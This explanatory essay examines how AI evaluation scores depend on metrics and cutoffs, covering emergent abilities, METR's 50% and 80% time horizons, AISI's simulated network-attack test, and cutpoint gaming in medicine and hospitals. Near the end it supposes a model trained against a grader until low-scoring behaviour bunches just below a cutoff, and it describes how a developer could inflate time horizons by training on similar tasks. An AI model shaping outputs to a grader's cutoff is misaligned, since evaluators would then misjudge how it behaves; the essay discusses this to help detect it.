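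Gaps in size between models can also make a rise look sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues had access to only four GPT-3 models, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next. Replying to critics in the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepted that accuracy might rise smoothly if there were enough models in between, but argued that the rise still couldn't be predicted from the flat part of the curve.

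### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Some jumps remain when the scoring is continuous. In one example from Wei's post, models converted phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, and their loss (a continuous measure of how little probability they give the right answer) still had a large kink. On some other tasks, partial-credit scores rose sharply at the same model size as exact-match scores. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps and leave others. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, although measures such as word length and vocabulary are only distantly related to the ability to solve a problem.

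In the most informative work on this side, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers. They used hundreds of random starting points at each model size and tested the models on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that had learned the general method and one that had not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. But researchers usually train only one model per size, so a chart of their results jumps whenever one model has not learned the method and the next larger one has.

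The split remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error. They found the same split on MMLU after partly resetting a small language model and retraining it 80 times. With one mix of training data, some runs scored near 0% because they had not learned the answer format, and the rest scored at least 25%, the rate for guessing. So a jump from one model to the next can be real but partly due to luck. Training frontier models 80 times is too expensive, so it's hard to know how far this applies to them.

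Alpay and Alakkad (2026) came closer to Schaeffer's view in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*. They proved that a score with a cutoff can jump from 0 to 1 while the underlying quantity rises in arbitrarily small steps. In their example, the quantity is 1 − 1/n, where n is the scale of the model, and the cutoff is 0.9. The score jumps at n = 10, although the quantity is only about 0.011 higher than at n = 9. This theorem does little more than state carefully what a cutoff does. More usefully, they showed that if the error on each part of an answer shrinks in proportion to $n^{-\alpha}$, a model has to be about $k^{1/\alpha}$ times larger to cross a high cutoff when all k parts must be right than when only one must be. With ten parts and α = 0.5, it has to be about 100 times larger.

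Their test on nine trained models is much less convincing. On one group of six questions, each needing two correct answers, eight models got none right and the ninth got all six. Alpay and Alakkad read this as the predicted artefact. But the partial-credit score also jumped, from at most 1 out of 6 for the other eight models to 6 out of 6, so the metric can't be the whole explanation. The researchers call the test "deliberately small" and do not treat it as evidence for the theorem.

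### When the whole task is what counts

Wei's other objection was that exact match is often what people want. If someone asks for 15 + 23, 37 is useless even though it is close. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports a related reply, that even a continuous curve can contain an important jump if performance rises from below a meaningful baseline to above it. A smooth metric can also make a big practical change look trivial. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% barely shows on a chart, but it increases the pass rate on a 100-step task from 37% to 90%.

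Cyberattacks are a current example of a task where finishing matters, because an attacker who gets stuck halfway has not taken over the network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The completion rate therefore rose from 0% to 30%, while the average rose by six steps.

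As a rough calculation, suppose all the steps are equally hard and an attempt ends at the first step the model fails. Averages of 16 and 22 steps then imply success rates of about 95.3% and 97.6% per step, and completion rates of about 22% and 46%. Halving the failure rate per step could therefore produce a gap of roughly the size AISI saw. Ten attempts per model is also very few. If three completions fell at random among the 20 attempts, all three would go to the same model about one time in five.

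There is still evidence of a real advance. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published the following month, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also exceeded AISI's earlier trend on a separate set of shorter tasks, so all-or-nothing scoring of one long attack can't explain the whole advance.

### What a jump in a pass rate is evidence of

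If the test is large enough, a jump in the pass rate is good evidence that the model now finishes the whole task much more often, but not that the underlying skill changed suddenly, because steady improvement can produce the same curve. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

Evaluators can often learn more by scoring each step separately. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) compared 19 models whose scores stayed near zero until training reached about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, then rose sharply. In one set of problems the last step was a simple division, a skill that shouldn't appear only in the largest models, so the study suggests that errors from earlier steps were accumulating. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends further checks, including separating tasks by difficulty,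 varying the prompts and looking inside the model for signs of progress before the jump. A jump that still appears after these checks is more likely to be a real change in the model.

Jumps in pass rates are harder to predict than to explain. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that smooth measures could forecast exact-match scores, and the formula suggests why this would be difficult even for someone who has followed per-step accuracy closely. On a 100-step task, a forecaster who expects 98% accuracy per step will predict a pass rate of 13%, but if accuracy turns out to be 99%, the pass rate will be 37%.

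## How much does the required success rate change the measured time horizon?

A model's time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success drops to a required rate. For recent AI models, raising that rate from 50% to 80% makes the time horizon roughly five to eleven times shorter. METR, the non-profit that publishes these estimates, is best known for its 50% figures. Changing the required rate can also reverse a ranking of models, just as changing a cutoff on scores can.

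### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To measure how long each one takes a person, METR times skilled professionals and takes the geometric mean of the successful completion times. If a task has no usable time, a researcher estimates its length. The AI model then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.

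Next, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks towards 0% on very long ones. If a task takes a person time t, the model's predicted chance of success is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

METR estimates h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the fraction is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success declines, because each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by $2^{\beta}$. Setting P equal to any chosen rate p and solving for t gives

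$$\text{horizon at rate } p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At 80%, the expression in brackets is 1/4, so the horizon is h divided by $4^{1/\beta}$. The flatter the curve (the smaller β is), the more this shortens the horizon. The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and about a tenth of it if β is 0.6.

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can pass some two-hour tasks every time and fail others every time. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore help with only some of the tasks it failed.

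### A ranking that reverses at 80%

When METR first published results for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, the model had the longest 50% horizon so far, at 4 hours 49 minutes, although the 95% interval ran from under two hours to more than 20. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. The previous leader, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 53 minutes and an 80% horizon of 32 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore ranked higher at the 50% success rate and lower at 80%, although the 80% figures are close.

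All these figures come from version 1.0 of METR's task suite. They imply a slope (β) of about 0.58 for Opus 4.5 and 0.82 for Codex-Max, from which the formula gives each model's horizon at any success rate.

| Required success rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (calculated) | 52 hours | 16 hours |
| 50% (published) | 4 h 49 min | 2 h 53 min |
| 80% (published) | 27 min | 32 min |
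| 90% (calculated) | 7 min | 12 min |
| 99% (calculated) | 7 seconds | 39 seconds |

The two curves cross at a success rate of about 74%, on tasks of around 49 minutes. Opus 4.5 has the longer time horizon at any lower rate, and Codex-Max has the longer one at any higher rate. The calculated rows show only what the fitted curves imply. METR did not have enough suitable tasks to measure success rates of 90% or 99%, and the 99% figures depend almost entirely on the curves' slopes.

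A similar reversal occurred a few months earlier. The forum user tdo noted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025) that Grok 4 had a longer 50% horizon than o3, at 1 hour 50 minutes against 1 hour 32 minutes. But o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the best 80% horizon before GPT-5, at 20 minutes, so Grok 4's must have been shorter.

These reversals are weak evidence that one model is more reliable than another. METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same two numbers, h and β, as every other point on the curve, so it is not a separate measurement. One of the original paper's main authors wrote, in a note on its limitations published by METR, that the 80% figure began as "kind of an afterthought/robustness check". The same author had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true 50% horizon was closer to 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. A ranking at 80% also depends on the slope, which is hard to estimate.

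### Why failing easy tasks can lengthen the horizon

In March 2026, METR published an analysis of how much its results depended on its statistical choices. The analysis focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon, about 12 hours on version 1.1 of the suite. In one test, the analyst replaced the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes. Although this made the model's results strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours.

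The cause is the shape of the logistic curve. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. The fitting method penalises confident wrong predictions heavily. A failure to which the curve gave a 0.1% chance counts ten times as much as one to which it gave a 50% chance, so a few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve flatter.

Flattening the curve lowers the predicted success rates for short tasks and raises them for long ones, which shortens the 80% horizon and lengthens the 50% horizon. Results on very long tasks would normally keep the predictions for long tasks from rising, but the suite had no tasks over 30 hours.

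A rough reconstruction from the published figures gives Opus 4.6 a β of about 0.6 with its actual results, which implies a 2% chance of failing a one-minute task and a 37% chance of passing a 30-hour task. Removing the failures on short tasks raises β to about 0.9, and the chances become 0.3% and 25%. The predicted success rate on long tasks falls even though the model's actual performance on them hasn't changed.

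METR's fitting procedure also mistakenly penalized steep slopes until 3 March 2026, which flattened the curves. Removing the penalty reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons.

The analyst then tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. Some allowed for occasional failures on easy tasks, and others did not assume a logistic shape. For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. Compared with METR's method, most of the alternatives gave a shorter 50% horizon and a longer 80% horizon, so METR's standard curve probably exaggerates the gap between the two.

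The method that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit used the same slope for every model. For Opus 4.6, it gives horizons of about 8 hours 20 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 36 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about five instead of ten. With equal slopes, the models' curves can't cross, so the model with the longest 50% horizon also has the longest 80% horizon. The method's success suggests that METR has too little data to estimate each model's slope well, though it doesn't prove that the true slopes are equal. The reversal between Opus 4.5 and Codex-Max could easily be noise.

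### What an 80% success rate refers to

Analysts can get very different 80% horizons from the same data, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, describes two definitions. Under the first, the 80% horizon is the length at which the model would pass a task of average difficulty for that length 80% of the time. Under the second, it is the length at which the model would pass a random task of that length 80% of the time, and that task might be unusually hard. The second is closer to what someone handing over work needs to know.

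At a 50% success rate, the reanalysis gives the same time horizon for a task of average difficulty as for a random task. At 80%, the two horizons differ by roughly a factor of ten, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. For one recent model, apparently Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and 5 minutes for a random task. METR's figure was 42 minutes.

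The reanalysis originally claimed that METR was using the more flattering definition. People who work with METR disagreed in the comments, pointing out that METR fits its curve to all the tasks of a given length, including hard ones, so its result should be closer to the figure for a random task. The author accepted that the claim was wrong. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the reanalysis had treated errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty, which would make its 5-minute figure too low. The dispute shows that an 80% horizon can be uncertain by a large factor, even leaving aside whether the tasks are realistic.

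### How the choice of tasks affects the estimate

The METR analyst considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. About 15% of the tasks are public, so the analyst recalculated the horizons using only the private ones. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of this drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five public tasks in AI research. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had passed between 0% and 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 passed 86% on one and 100% on the other three. Training on the public tasks could explain the higher scores, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised information about them. The tasks involve optimising programs, which Opus 4.6 also does well on other tests.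 The analyst concluded that the scores were probably genuine and that a few tasks can greatly affect a horizon.

Task lengths are also uncertain. The analyst estimated that 80% of individual human attempts take a time within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the tasks that appear longest are more likely to have overestimated lengths, which inflates the best models' 50% horizons. The same noise tends to lower 80% horizons.

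To estimate the effect, the analyst added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to the case of no noise. Under METR's standard curve, the correction reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes with only private tasks. The corresponding 80% horizons were 1 hour 16 minutes and 1 hour 1 minute. This kind of extrapolation is very uncertain, and the analyst warned against relying on the exact figures. Still, a 50% horizon of half the 12-hour figure is plausible.

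METR also changed the suite in January 2026, moving from version 1.0, with 170 tasks, to version 1.1, with 228. According to METR, the number of tasks of eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31, but people had been timed on only five of the 31. The table gives 50% horizons in hours.

| Model | Suite version | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.1 to 4.7 |
| GPT-5 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 |
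| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 1.8 to 20.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.1 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1, after the March correction | 12 | 5.3 to 66 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.1, after the March correction | at least 16 | 8.5 to 55 |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% between versions, mostly because of the new tasks and chance variation between runs. Comparing one model's version 1.0 figure with another's version 1.1 figure would mix the effect of the version change with any real difference between the models.

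The intervals for the last two models are wide because the models passed many of the hardest tasks. To locate the limit of a model's abilities, METR needs some tasks that the model can solve and some that it can't, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Cotra (2026) made the same point about Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, shortly after joining METR, and did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

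Mythos Preview was even closer to the limit of what the suite could measure, since only five tasks were 16 hours or longer. When METR added the model in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. Mythos Preview has a longer estimated horizon than Opus 4.6, but the upper end of its interval is lower, which illustrates how little the data limit either model's horizon from above.

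In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), using an updated suite that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is presumably a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline number.

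### Is 50% too low a standard?

When METR published the Mythos Preview result, some commentators worried that AI had become too capable for the chart to measure. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that this was true only at an "arbitrary" success rate of 50%, and that the existing tasks would still be hard enough to test the model at 80%, and more so at 95%. He also argued that generative AI's main weakness is unreliability, which a chart requiring only 50% success does not address.

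METR agrees that the 50% horizon is not the length of task people can safely delegate. In its note on limitations, METR says some tasks are worth automating only at success rates above 98%, because mistakes are harmful or hard to spot. Where someone can easily check the result and discard failures, 50% may be enough.

METR defends its headline success rate on the grounds that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to grow in a similar way. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises the tasks as unrealistic and the sample of human participants as small and biased, but also accepts that the rates of improvement are similar. If the ratio between two horizons stays constant, they double equally often, and the one requiring a higher success rate reaches any given length later. Since 2023, horizons on version 1.1 have doubled about every 131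 days. At that pace, an 80% horizon that is a fifth of the 50% horizon is about 10 months behind it, and one that is a tenth is about 14 months behind.

This is a good answer to doubts about the long-run trend, but it doesn't address Marcus's point about what models can do reliably now. The similarity of the trends is also less informative than it seems, because each model's two horizons come from the same fitted curve, so the trends can diverge only if the slope changes between models. The horizons can still move in opposite directions from one model to another. From Codex-Max to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon rose by 67% while the 80% horizon fell by 16%.

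Marcus also noted that there are no data for success rates of 95% or 99%. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than its whole suite had in version 1.1. That number is plausible because if a model passes all 300 independent tasks, its failure rate is unlikely to be above 1%, while passing all of 30 tasks would rule out only failure rates above roughly 10%. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

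Another objection is that METR has too few tasks for its 50% figures. Shashwat Goel wrote that 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models advanced during 2025. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of tasks of one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, partly because it failed every task of two to four hours. Goel thought there were only six of those, mostly cybersecurity contests. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* misread Goel's critique and reported that the whole test had only 14 samples.

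Goel also explained how a developer could game the chart. The topics of the tasks are public, and many tasks in the important range involve cybersecurity or machine learning. A company could train its model on similar problems, and passing just one or two more tasks would noticeably lengthen the model's horizon. Goel said developers already train for these skills for commercial reasons, but did not accuse any company of gaming the chart deliberately.

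METR's comparison of public and private tasks suggests that most models did not benefit from having seen the published tasks, but it cannot rule out gains from training on similar problems, which would raise scores on the private tasks too. METR acknowledges in its note that the shortage of tasks longer than two hours had become a problem. It argues that the long-run trend is more robust than any single estimate because the horizons span several orders of magnitude. Doubling or halving one model's horizon makes little difference to that trend, but it can easily change which of two current models is ahead.

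### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) used the company's records of its own work to report how often its coding agents completed research tasks without help. It gave the success rate for tasks of a fixed length, whereas METR reports the task length that corresponds to a fixed success rate.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
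|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam used data of this kind to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about AI's present abilities. Naam calculated 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. Estimates based on METR's chart were about 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times longer.

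The gap is large, but those longer figures are extrapolations, not METR measurements. They are based on a general index of AI capabilities and its past relationship with METR's 80% horizons. METR's task lengths are also based on people new to a project, and Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If specialists were ten times faster, the gap would shrink to about three- or fourfold. The messiness of real work could explain much of the remaining gap, since METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

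Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. The success rates in the table point the same way. Fitting METR's formula to the two figures for each month, and placing each group of tasks at the geometric midpoint of its range, gives these rough horizons:

| Required success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
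| 50% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min |

The 50% horizon rises by a factor of 2.6 and the 80% horizon by only 1.3.

The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the data, however, because they extrapolate from tasks of two hours or more to tasks of about 15 minutes. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the calculated 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes instead of 16. Worse performance on long tasks would have made the model look more reliable on short ones, the same kind of distortion that METR found with Opus 4.6. OpenAI's success rates on tasks shorter than an hour are better evidence of reliability than any curve fitted to longer tasks.

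Success also depends heavily on the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates for broader categories from August to October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. In both sets, the highest and lowest rates differ by more than the 11 points that separated two-to-four-hour tasks from four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. The type of task may therefore be a better guide than its length when deciding which work to hand over.

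## How can a cutoff be chosen to favour a conclusion?

Someone who wants a particular result can pick the cutoff after seeing the scores. If the cutoff is already fixed, they can concentrate on the cases that fall just short of it. Or they can choose an easy comparison, such as a beginner's score at a video game, and call everything above it superhuman. People can do all of this in good faith, and readers can rarely tell from the published number alone whether they did.

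### Picking the cutoff after seeing the scores

An advocate for Model A from the earlier example would set the cutoff at 4, where the gap is widest in A's favour. At that cutoff, 30% of A's conversations and 90% of B's count as bad behaviour. The advocate could explain that users would start to notice the behaviour at 4. An advocate for Model B would choose 9 and report that A produced extreme cases in 10% of conversations and B in none, adding that only extreme cases do real damage. Both explanations sound reasonable, and a reader who sees only one of them can't tell whether the advocate thought of it before or after seeing the scores.

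The statistical evidence is much stronger for the gap at a cutoff of 4 than for the gap at 9. Only two of the 40 conversations scored 9 or higher, and chance would put both in the same model's set about half the time. At a cutoff of 4, the split is 6 against 18, which would arise by chance about once in 4,000 comparisons. Choosing the best of all nine possible cutoffs makes a chance result at most nine times as likely, so the gap at 4 is almost certainly real.

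The best evidence on the effects of such a search comes from cancer research. Doctors often measure a marker, such as the amount of a protein in a tumour, and want to know whether it predicts survival. In the "optimal cutpoint" method, researchers try every observed value of the marker as a cutoff, each time splitting the patients into high and low groups and testing whether survival differs. They then report the cutoff with the smallest P-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the marker were unrelated to survival.

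In *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors*, Altman, Lausen and colleagues (1994) warned against searching for an "optimal" cutoff. Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, complained that the method was still common in cancer journals and restated the main result, that the search finds a "significant" effect for a useless marker about 40% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

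Each cutoff tried is another chance of a false positive. Ten independent tests at the 5% significance level would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ is 0.40. A search for a favourable cutoff usually tries many more than ten, but neighbouring cutoffs split the patients almost identically, so their results mostly repeat each other.

Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher, in *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor*, showed that searching for the best cutoff can produce a false effect. They used data on 109 breast cancer patients, including each patient's S-phase fraction, the percentage of tumour cells that are copying their DNA. They shuffled these values at random among the patients, which removed any real link with survival, and then searched for the best cutoff. In 100 repetitions they found a significant effect 44 times. None of the estimated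 effects was close to zero, because they always chose a cutoff where the groups happened to differ. The ordinary 95% confidence interval excluded the true value in 39 of the 100 repetitions.

### Correcting for the search

Researchers who have already searched can adjust the P-value. If z is the uncorrected test statistic, φ(z) the height of the standard normal curve at that point, and ε the fraction of values that the search ignores at each end of the range, one approximate correction is

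$$P_{\text{corrected}} \approx \varphi(z)\left[\left(z - \frac{1}{z}\right)\ln\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{4}{z}\right]$$

In the unshuffled breast cancer data, the search chose a cutoff of 10.7% and gave a P-value of 0.007, or a z of about 2.70. The search ignored the lowest and highest tenths of the values, so ε is 0.1 and the corrected P-value is 0.123. In the shuffled data, the formula reduced the number of false alarms from 44 to 5, as it should. Altman's rule of thumb is that a P-value of 0.002 from a search is roughly equivalent to an ordinary P-value of 0.05.

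*TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma*, a 2026 study of a gene in brain tumours, shows how easily a search for the best cutoff can create an apparent finding. The analysis found no link with survival when it used the full range of the gene's activity. Searching for a cutoff then produced "significant" effects in two of three groups of patients, with high activity looking harmful in both. In the third group, the best cutoff made high activity look protective.

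| Marker and patients | P-value after the search | Corrected P-value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIB1, breast cancer | 0.0224 | 0.29 | Altman |
| S-phase fraction, breast cancer | 0.0028 | 0.06 | Altman |
| S100, melanoma | below 0.001 | below 0.025 | Altman |
| S-phase fraction, breast cancer (another study) | 0.007 | 0.123 | Holländer and colleagues |
| TMEM164, brain tumours, group 1 | 0.0041 | 0.094 | *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* |
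| TMEM164, brain tumours, group 2 | 0.0295 | 0.498 | *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* |
| TMEM164, brain tumours, group 3 | 0.0825 | 0.700 | *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* |

Only the melanoma result remains below 0.05. The cases in the table were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they are not a fair sample of cancer research.

Searching for a cutoff also exaggerates the size of an effect. In the breast cancer data, patients above the chosen cutoff appeared to have 2.37 times the risk of relapse or death, with a 95% interval of 1.27 to 4.43. Holländer and colleagues shrank the estimate to 2.10 and calculated a new interval with the bootstrap, repeating the search in every resample. The new interval was 0.74 to 5.97, which includes 1, the value for no effect. Researchers can also use cross-validation, choosing the cutoff on one part of the data and measuring the effect on the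 rest. In the simulations in *A simulation study of cross validation* (Faraggi and Simon, 1996), the ordinary search overstated the relative risk by about 10%, while cross-validation understated it by at most 5%.

An AI grader's ten-point scale allows only nine cutoffs, so the correction can be simpler. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest P-value by nine. This is safe but a little too strict, because neighbouring cutoffs give similar results.

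These corrections only account for chance. If two models' cumulative curves really cross, advocates of each model can truthfully say that it does better at their chosen cutoff, and even a million conversations wouldn't change that. Adjusting P-values can't settle whether frequent moderate misbehaviour is worse than rare extreme misbehaviour.

### Working on the cases near the line

People who know where a cutoff is and benefit from a higher count can raise the count by concentrating on cases just below the cutoff. Suppose the pass mark is 60, and a teacher has 20 hours for extra lessons, each of which raises one pupil's score by a point. Using the hours on four pupils who score 55 gets four more pupils to the pass mark, while using them on one pupil who scores 40 gets only one there, although the total gain is 20 points either way. Extra lessons for a pupil who already scores 80 would not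 change the pass rate.

Ho and colleagues cite Neal and Schanzenbach (2007) as evidence that judging schools by the share of proficient pupils may lead them to do this. Neal and Schanzenbach studied fifth-graders in Chicago's public schools after the city tied consequences to test results in 1996, and again after No Child Left Behind took effect in 2002. They compared these pupils with earlier ones who had similar starting scores. Pupils in the middle of the range, near the pass mark, gained in reading and mathematics, while the weakest pupils did not.

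We would expect this pattern from the incentive, though test scores can't show directly how teachers spent their time. The pattern doesn't imply cheating. The pupils who passed had higher scores than they would otherwise have had, but the pass rate gave too favourable an impression of how everyone else had done.

In 2000 the UK government promised that by 2004 nobody would spend more than four hours in an emergency department in England. The final rule required hospitals to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of patients within that time, and the government lowered the figure to 95% in 2010. By 2011, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine equivalent to about $300 for each patient over the limit, roughly twice the average payment for treating a patient. Some managers lost their jobs over poor results.

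*Analysis of the distribution of time that patients spend in emergency departments* (Locker and Mason, 2005) found that departures from major English emergency departments in April 2004 bunched just before the four-hour limit. VoxEU, an economics website, reported that in 2011–13 more than 10% of patients left in the last ten minutes before the limit, a period that makes up about 4% of the four hours.

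The bunching just before the four-hour limit grew as more patients left within it. The review *Emergency department crowding* summarises a study of 735,588 visits to 15 hospitals. The share of patients who left within four hours rose from 83.9% to 96.3%, and the share who left in the last 20 minutes before the limit rose from 4.7% in 2003 to 8.4% in 2006.

### Bunching as a test

Economists use bunching to measure how people respond to a limit. They fit a smooth curve to the parts of the distribution well away from the limit, extend it through the region near the limit, and compare it with the actual counts there. An excess just inside the limit and a shortage just beyond it suggest that the limit changed what people did or what they recorded. The method doesn't require data from before the limit existed, which is useful here because England kept no systematic national records of these waits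 before 2004.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, applied the method to hospital records from April 2011 to March 2013. They estimated that the target shortened the stays of the patients it affected by 19 minutes, or 8%. It also led doctors to order more tests and admit more patients to wards, apparently in some cases only to meet the target, and government payments for inpatient care rose by about 5%. They quote a medical student who said that "patients are referred to by their time".

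Yet the target seems to have saved lives. Among affected patients, deaths within 30 days fell by 14%. Gruber and colleagues attributed this to shorter waits rather than to extra admissions. The fall in deaths varied between groups whose waits the target had shortened by different amounts, but it did not vary with how crowded the wards were, which affected how many extra patients doctors admitted. The estimate assumes that the patients staff hurried through were otherwise similar to the rest, which the researchers could check only for recorded characteristics. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat bunching as proof of harm.

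Some of the bunching may have existed only in the records. CHKS, a healthcare data company, found that hospitals had recorded over 300 deaths in emergency departments in the 239th minute after arrival and fewer than 25 in the 241st. A target can make doctors discharge people sooner, but it can't plausibly change the minute in which patients die, so staff most likely adjusted the times. If they did the same for patients who survived, the real reduction in waits was smaller than 19 minutes.

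CHKS also found large differences between hospital organisations. In one, the most common length of stay was 25 minutes, and in another it was almost 240. National figures can therefore hide where most of the bunching occurs.

Recorded times also depend on when the clock starts. Mason, Locker and colleagues (2007), in *What are the organisational factors that influence waiting times in Emergency Departments?*, interviewed staff at English and Welsh hospitals. Of 120 departments, staff at 49 said they deliberately made patients queue before registering them, and about a third did so every day for minor cases. If the clock starts at registration, the queue shortens the recorded stay without shortening the real one. A bunching test would miss this because it detects only changes around the limit, and a late start shifts the whole distribution.

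The same test could be useful for AI results. Seven of Model B's conversations scored 6 and only two scored 7. A developer could produce a pattern like this by training the model against the grader until most of its 7s became 6s. But 20 conversations are far too few to tell whether this happened. Even if scores of 6 and 7 were equally likely, nine conversations would include at least seven 6s about 9% of the time. Any distribution that peaks at 6 also has fewer 7s than 6s.

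A ten-point scale also leaves few points for fitting a smooth curve, whereas the hospital records gave times to the minute. An evaluator who suspects bunching could ask another grader to score the same conversations on a finer scale. If the conversations that scored 6 are nearly as bad as the 7s, the model may have learned where the cutoff is without behaving much better. The evaluator could also compare the model with versions from before anyone announced the cutoff.

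### Choosing what counts as human level

An AI developer can also set a cutoff by choosing what to compare the model with. Google's page for Gemini Ultra, which was announced in December 2023, compared the model's score of 90.0% on MMLU with a mark of 89.8% for human experts, and described it as the first model to outperform them. The gap is roughly the same as the standard error of the model's score, which is about a quarter of a percentage point for a test of about 14,000 questions. The human mark was also an estimate, which MMLU's creators based on strong candidates' results in real exams where they could find them and on educated guesses elsewhere.

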